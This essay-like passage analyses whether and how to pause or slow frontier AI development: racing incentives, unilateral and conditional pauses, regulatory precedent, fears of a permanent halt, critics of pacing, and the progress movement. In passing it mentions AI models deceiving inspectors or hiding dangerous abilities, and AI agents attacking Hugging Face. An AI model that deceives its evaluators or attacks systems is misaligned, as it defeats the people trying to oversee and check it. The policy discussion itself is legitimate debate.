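A developer might agree that everyone should stop and still refuse to stop alone. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two developers each score extinction as 0 and the present world as 70. If superintelligence goes well, the developer who builds it scores 100 and the other scores 50. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a race that ends well is worth an average of 75 to each. The table shows one developer's average score at two levels of risk, assuming the risk is the same whether one or both build it.

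| Your choice | 20% risk, rival stops | 20% risk, rival races | 40% risk, rival stops | 40% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Race | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. They both race and score 60, although they would score 70 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by breaking a promise to stop, so they need penalties for racing. At 40 per cent, neither wants to race if the other stops, so they need only a reliable way to check on each other. With these scores, the incentive to race when the other stops disappears at 30 per cent. Agreement therefore becomes easier if developers come to believe the danger is high.

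Stopping alone is harder to justify, and late in 2026 Buterin had a dispute about it with Scott Alexander, one of his intellectual heroes. Alexander had criticised people who tell AI companies and their employees to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If rivals keep racing, he would fall back on what he calls Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies stay as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that SURA would weaken the companies Plan C relies on, in return for a slightly better chance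 of a worldwide pause that will probably not happen.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, since in both, the good side is supposed to build the dangerous technology first. He uses one of Alexander's old essays against him. In it, Alexander praised reasoned debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect, because everyone in the race can believe they are the good side.

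EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects several such companies to grow suspicious of one another and race.

The table partly supports each of them. At a risk of 40 per cent, a developer whose rival is racing scores 45 by joining and 30 by staying out, which favours Alexander. But this assumes that joining doesn't change the risk. If a closer race makes both developers careless and pushes the risk above 60 per cent, joining scores less than 30, and the developer should stay out even though the rival is racing.

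A company can also pause conditionally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company halt work on more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if the pause does not lead others to pause. This would limit what the company loses if nobody follows. But it might tempt rivals to wait until the company gives up, so the pause would have to last long enough for governments to respond.

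According to EconoTimes, Buterin also wants to spread defensive AI widely and to keep the parts of a powerful model in different countries, so that no organisation holds all of it. He sympathises with companies that publish their models for anyone to run, since other countries would otherwise depend on a few firms. Publishing models fits his fear of concentrated power better than it fits his soft pause, because nobody can take back a published model.

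### When defence and attack use the same AI

An AI that can design a virus might also design a vaccine. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asks whether we should give up the vaccine out of fear of the virus. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, technologist and investor Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar point about computer security. He argues that wide access to AI is the best way to help defenders protect their own systems, and that concentrated power is the greater danger.

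How much an AI helps attackers and defenders depends on what each still has to do after using it. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers within hours, so an AI that finds flaws may help defenders more, as long as they get it first and people install the fixes. Defenders are worse placed in biology, because an attacker needs to release a virus only once, while they have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. Giving both sides the same AI could therefore make computers safer and pandemics more likely.

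People could also get much of the benefit of AI without superintelligence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps people develop medicines but has no plans of its own and cannot break into a computer. Narrow tools can still do harm, and researchers used them to design the dangerous proteins that slipped past DNA screening. But a government can restrict a tool for designing toxins without restricting most other research, which is easier than removing a general agent's ability to deceive its inspectors while keeping its ability to cure diseases.

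Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He therefore disagrees with supporters of the AI exception mainly about whether such a model is possible, and less about what to do if it is.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| Technology | Commercial value of what people gave up | Who could have made it | How others can check |
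|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little at the time | A small number of laboratories | Grant conditions and published results |
| Nuclear weapons | Very little | States | Inspectors track uranium and plutonium |
| CFCs | Large, but companies could sell substitutes | Chemical companies | Air samples |
| Human cloning | Small | Skilled laboratories and clinics | Difficult before a birth, easy afterwards |
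| Mirror bacteria | Small, since chemists can make the molecules | A few laboratories, and not yet | Funding records and published results |
| Advanced AI | Very large | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Large data centres are easy to find, but what runs in them is not easy to see |

Judged by commercial value, AI is the hardest technology to hold back. The others offered modest profits or had good substitutes, and a company that gave them up could carry on with most of its business. Narrow AI could partly replace superintelligence, but not for an investor who hopes to automate nearly all work. AI's military value makes restraint harder still, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have it.

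The small number of developers makes advanced AI easier to restrict for now. Only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. They depend on advanced chips that come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Restricting CFCs meant dealing with many more factories, and a determined scientist could work on mirror life with equipment found in many laboratories.

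Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, much as they track uranium. But a given amount of computing power, unlike a given amount of uranium, becomes more useful as programmers improve their methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued for five years, developers could reach the same level with about a 180th of the computing power. To keep a limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it by more than 99 per cent, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies and universities that the original rule did not cover.

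## Does opposing AI harm the cause of progress?

A techno-optimist could believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still decide not to say so in public. She might expect voters and officials to hear only that technology is dangerous, and to respond by making it harder to build reactors, houses and vaccine factories. If she is right, people who campaign for an exception for AI are harming the other technologies they support, and may not get the restriction on AI that they want.

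### The single-dial theory

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, described this reasoning in 2023. He was trying to explain why Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he respects, had published what he thought were strangely bad arguments against worrying about AI. He guessed that they thought public debate was too crude for better arguments.

According to the single-dial theory, a society in effect has one control for progress, which thousands of decisions about permits, licences and bans turn up or down for housing and energy as well as AI. Ideally, society would speed up everything except the few things that could kill everybody, but the theory holds that this is politically impossible and that asking for it slows everything down. The resulting AI rules protect established companies and hamper useful products without preventing a catastrophe, and a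 poorer society then makes worse decisions, including about AI. Anyone who believes this will judge a public argument by its effect on overall progress rather than by whether it is true. They can still work on AI risk, but only quietly, with officials and companies who can handle detail.

Mowshowitz's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when people mostly argued about whether to have more or fewer restrictions, rather than which ones worked. In March 2020 Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups deliberately infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen thought this would in practice amount to the weak Dutch lockdown. Hanson protested that he had never suggested letting the virus run wild. Cowen replied that every proposal "gets filtered through public choice", meaning the incentives of politics, and that governments could send only "a very blunt set of messages".

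In that exchange, Cowen reasons this way about a pandemic, but he gave different reasons for going ahead with AI. In March 2023 he argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the results of such a large change, and he worried about China developing advanced AI first. Mowshowitz adds that Cowen has supported private technical work on extinction risk. The theory is therefore an interpretation of Cowen, not a view he has stated. Andreessen comes closer to it when he denies that these disputes are about individual technologies, but he also seems to sincerely think that AI is safe and good.

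Mowshowitz believes that the dial "somewhat exists". If he could, he would turn it up about as far as it goes, even with AI included, because he thinks people with more to hope for would handle AI more wisely. But he also noticed that people became more sensible about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors during the pandemic, and he credits those who kept insisting on the details.

One of his readers objected that people who act on the theory help to make it true. Early in the pandemic, officials told the public that masks didn't work, when they could have said that masks were scarce and that nurses needed them most, so the public never had a chance to show that it could follow the longer message. Similarly, optimists who treat every warning about AI as an attack on technology teach their listeners that worrying about AI means opposing technology. The dial might exist even if nobody behaved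 like this, but its effect would probably be weaker.

Mowshowitz proposed a bargain between the two sides. People who fear AI would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and would try to persuade officials and companies privately rather than build a mass movement. In return, optimists would help with that persuasion, and those who didn't want to discuss extinction in public would decline to discuss it rather than dismiss it with unsound arguments. He also suggested that, instead of a slowdown, people ask for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Nobody could enforce such a bargain, since neither side has a leader who can commit the rest.

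### How large would the damage have to be?

Even if the dial is real, opposing AI could still be worthwhile. Suppose a campaign against superintelligence delayed all other progress by a tenth of a year. By the rough calculation given earlier, delaying everything that reduced child mortality after 1990 by a full year would have caused about 7 million more deaths by 2021, so a tenth of a year would have caused about 700,000.

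That is a terrible loss, but it is only about 0.009 per cent of the number of people now alive. If we count every life equally and ignore future generations, a campaign that reduced the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth it. If the campaign delayed everything else by a full year, it would have to reduce the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. These figures count only one benefit of progress, the survival of children, so the true thresholds are higher. But someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10 or 20 per cent, and that a campaign could noticeably reduce it, would still favour the campaign unless the thresholds were many times higher.

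The theory depends more on the claim that AI rules would fail to prevent a catastrophe than on the claim that they would harm other technologies. If the rules did not improve safety, no benefit would offset any harm they did to reactors or medicines.

### Precedent

Opposition to AI might also harm other technologies through the laws and agencies it leaves behind, even if voters understand that AI is a special case.

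Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives two examples of rules that restricted more than their supporters intended. In 1973 the United States banned supersonic flight over land because sonic booms rattled windows. The ban applied to speed rather than noise, so for decades it also stopped companies from flying newer designs with much quieter booms. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, lets people challenge projects in court over their environmental effects, and opponents of solar farms have used it to delay them.

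A limit on the computing power used to train AI has the same weakness as the limit on aircraft speed. Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, just as speed is only a rough sign of noise. Congress could have limited aircraft noise directly, because a microphone can measure it. Dangerous AI abilities would be harder to limit directly, because nobody can measure them as reliably and a model might hide them.

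In June 2026 the American government used export controls to ban Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI and wants a pause, called the government's reasons "boneheaded" but welcomed the ban. He says in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* that the precedent matters more than the reasons because it shows that governments can stop AI. Another speaker on the programme, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that technology companies were deluded to think they were untouchable, but feared "a small tyranny" in which officials pick their targets.

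People who worry about precedent can fairly cite this case, since a government that stops one product for bad reasons can stop another. But officials imposed the ban with powers they already had, so blocking new AI laws would not have prevented it. A clear law might have defined when the government could act.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency power to shut AI systems down. Its full licensing rules would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI budgets. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes an early critic who conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but still called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz answers that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that open models will never be restricted. He is right, but Congress could still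 write fixed thresholds into the law, or make the regulator's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

*The Pacing of the Frontier* grants that steering AI means giving some group of people the power to steer it, and that there are reasons to fear this. But an office that licenses AI models would have no authority over reactors or drugs, so its practices could spread to those fields only if other agencies copied them. The AI agencies are too new to show whether this will happen. Bans on human cloning did not spread to related research, which is mildly reassuring.

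### A pause that never ends

Supporters of a pause say that AI development can resume once it is safer. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) doubts this, arguing that only two forces drive AI progress. These are Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and the rapid growth of investment, which depends on investors expecting more progress. A pause would end that expectation, and the money would be hard to bring back. Wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of scarce funding.

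As evidence that investors are nervous, wolajacy cites the recent trouble over Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the stock market fell so far that President Trump stepped in to have Huang reinstated. The episode supports wolajacy's claim, but it also suggests that powerful people would move quickly to revive the industry after a pause.

Even an AI winter need not be permanent. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing at least fourfold a year. If it grew only at the pace of Moore's law, fourfold growth would take four years, so ten years of growth at the present rate would take forty. That is most of a lifetime for people hoping that AI will cure their diseases, but a short delay in the history of a civilisation. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field recovered both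 times, although no government had banned the research.

Three weeks before wolajacy's essay, Katja Grace (2026), known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a halt to AI development is unlikely to become permanent. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as good as its supporters say, she thinks, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. She also finds it odd to trust ourselves to build it but not our successors. In her view, too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little.

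But remembering a technology isn't enough to bring it back. Nobody forgot nuclear power, yet the United States started hardly any reactors for decades. Other countries kept building them, and American support for them has since grown again. A decades-long halt therefore seems quite possible, but a permanent one seems much less likely, especially for a technology that so many companies and armies want.

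We can calculate how likely a permanent stop would have to be to spoil the case for a pause. Score extinction as 0, a successful superintelligence as 100, and a future that never has superintelligence as *s*. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, but would become permanent with probability *r*. Going ahead now then scores 80 on average, and pausing is better if

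$$(1-r)\times 90+rs>80$$

which means that *r* must be less than 10/(90 − *s*). If life without superintelligence scores 70, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below 50 per cent. If it scores 10, the limit is 12.5 per cent. Wolajacy thinks this score should be very low, and turns the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book around to say that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". So wolajacy and Grace could agree on how likely a permanent stop is and still disagree about the pause.

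Some plans for a pause include conditions for ending it. Under Geoffrey Irving's proposal, a company that paused would resume work if others didn't join it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume slowly if China is determined to race. The statement that Bengio and Wozniak signed in 2025 gives more cause to worry about a permanent halt, because it requires approval that scientists or the public might never give.

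Opponents of a pause sometimes say both that nobody can stop AI and that a pause would last forever. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a pause should become more difficult to maintain as chips and methods improve. Someone could consistently believe that law-abiding countries would stop forever while others carried on, but their real fear would then be of rivals.

### The critics of pacing in autumn 2026

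Dario Amodei's call in September to slow AI development soon drew opposition. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that within 72 hours, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In answer, the article cites the economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century ago, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On 28 September, TIME published a direct reply to Amodei, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026).

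Two well-known critics gave their reasons in a column in the conservative outlet PJ Media. Alex Epstein, who has written books defending fossil fuels, says that opponents of AI, like opponents of oil and coal, deny the benefits, exaggerate the hazards and ignore ways to deal with them. He thinks AI could free teachers from marking and nurses from filling in forms. He blames expensive electricity on earlier policies, such as closing nuclear plants, and says that data centres need not raise prices if governments make it easier to build power stations.

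The column adds that data centres accounted for only 0.04 per cent of American water use in 2024. That is a good answer to fears of a national shortage, although a single large data centre can still strain a dry town's supply. None of this affects how dangerous superintelligence would be. Coal is also a poor example of a harmless technology that people foolishly feared, since it is the deadliest of the energy sources compared earlier, and nuclear power would have suited Epstein's argument better.

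Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, repeats the argument from technology's good record. He also objects to Senator Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the AI industry, because he thinks governments are bad at creating new technology and China is waiting to take the lead. Chinese systems, he says, would reflect their government's habits of censorship and surveillance.

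ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges that last argument. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies waited six months longer to release each model, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

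Longer tests before release would not slow what American companies build in private. Limits on computing power would, and ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. If computing power grows fourfold a year, halving a company's supply sets it back six months, which is nearly the whole current American lead. Chinese companies would also slow somewhat, unless spies still brought them American methods. Thierer therefore has a good argument against the United States alone making deep cuts in computing power, but a weaker one against longer tests before release.

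An agreement with China would deal with his worry if each side could check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express doubts that they could. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests left out underground tests because governments could not reliably detect them from a distance. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference, but China and the United States would have to let each other's inspectors in.

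El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* argues, as Naam does, that more capable AI can also make people safer by helping defenders. The writer favours testing models before release but opposes slowing everything else out of fear of the worst imaginable outcome. He also notes that two days after endorsing Amodei's call, Musk announced plans for four more versions of his own model.

Other critics doubt that there will be a sudden acceleration to slow down. The economist Noah Smith describes their case in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress in AI has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80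 per cent of the company's recent acceleration. If Garicano and Imas are right, a compulsory wait between generations of AI would barely delay companies, because they would take that long anyway, so the forecast of slower progress is a better argument against a full pause than against a speed limit.

### Do people who fear AI oppose other technologies?

Americans became more supportive of nuclear power while they were becoming more worried about AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and support for building more nuclear power plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2023. If attitudes to AI and other technologies moved together, support for nuclear power should have fallen. Other events could have caused the increase, such as the rise in energy prices after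 Russia invaded Ukraine, but fear of AI was evidently not strong enough to stop it.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. A national total like this can't show whether the people who fear AI are the same people who fear nuclear reactors. To test the single-dial theory properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI, nuclear power, vaccines and housing, and check whether their answers correlate after controlling for party and age.

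The people who know AI best are unlikely to dislike technology in general, and many of them are worried about it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of thousands of AI researchers. The typical researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

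The wider coalition is mixed. *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope all want tighter limits on AI. Sanders fits the theory well because he has long opposed nuclear power, but Gates founded a company that designs reactors and has spent billions on vaccines. A campaign that needs both men has a practical reason to keep to AI, because it would lose one of them if it took a position on reactors.

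Campaigns against data centres might draw on a general hostility to technology, but their usual complaints aren't evidence of it. People who object to higher electricity bills or the use of local water could object to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Whether the same groups also oppose solar farms and new housing would be better evidence.

A bill before Congress suggests that politicians can treat technologies differently. In *Let's get this done*, Tom Steyer, an investor who campaigns on climate change, supports the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for energy projects and make technology companies pay to connect their data centres to the grid. He says that unions, clean-energy companies and some environmental groups support it, although other environmental groups oppose it. As of December 2026, the House had not yet voted on it. The bill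 helps one industry build while charging another for its costs, which shouldn't be possible if politicians can only support or oppose technology as a whole. However, restricting superintelligence is much harder than deciding who pays for a power line.

The single-dial theory does better as an account of how people argue. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow AI if that became necessary, not to slow it now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz complains that many opponents immediately ignored this difference. But he also thinks the careful wording allowed so many people to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

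### The progress movement

In 2019 Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of "progress studies" to find out what causes progress and how to get more of it. The writer and technology entrepreneur Jason Crawford took the lead in organising it. One would expect people in this movement to be the most likely to reject the AI exception out of loyalty to technology.

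Some supporters of technological progress back AI despite their misgivings. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that most of the people he spoke to at the progress movement's first conference in 2024 were worried about AI safety and unsure where AI was leading. Most supported it anyway, "out of some generic loyalty to Progress". Alexander makes fun of this attitude but admits to sharing it a little. He also suspects that he sought out conversations about AI, so his impression may not represent the conference, and it dates from well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

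The same people made distinctions when they discussed other technologies. Supporters of solar and nuclear power argued about which deserved more effort. Speakers attacked bad regulation but agreed that governments should regulate for safety and the environment, and some accused established nuclear companies of lobbying for extra rules to keep out competitors. If they could tell good regulation of reactors from bad, they could presumably do the same for AI.

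In 2023, Crawford called for "solutionism", a middle position that means continuing to develop AI while working just as hard on its dangers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that grew out of similar ideas, has since moved closer to the AI exception. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the United States should prepare now in case it has to slow the automation of AI research, beginning with "low-regret" steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They also stress that slowing AI could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. Noah Smith, who published their essay on his blog, says he loves AI but also sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within two decades.

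In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo gives a reason why someone who likes technology might object to AI. She observes that earlier technology was supposed to give people more control over their lives, whereas some AI developers now openly aim to hand control to machines. She also mentions the growing backlash against technology across the United States, which a reporter thought people in Silicon Valley hadn't noticed.

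That backlash suggests that companies could also turn the dial down, if there is one, by pushing ahead with AI. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, which released little radiation, Americans became much more wary of nuclear power, and the industry suffered for decades. A serious AI disaster could do the same to unrelated technologies. Someone who believes the public can't tell one technology from another therefore has a particular reason to want the most dangerous one handled carefully.
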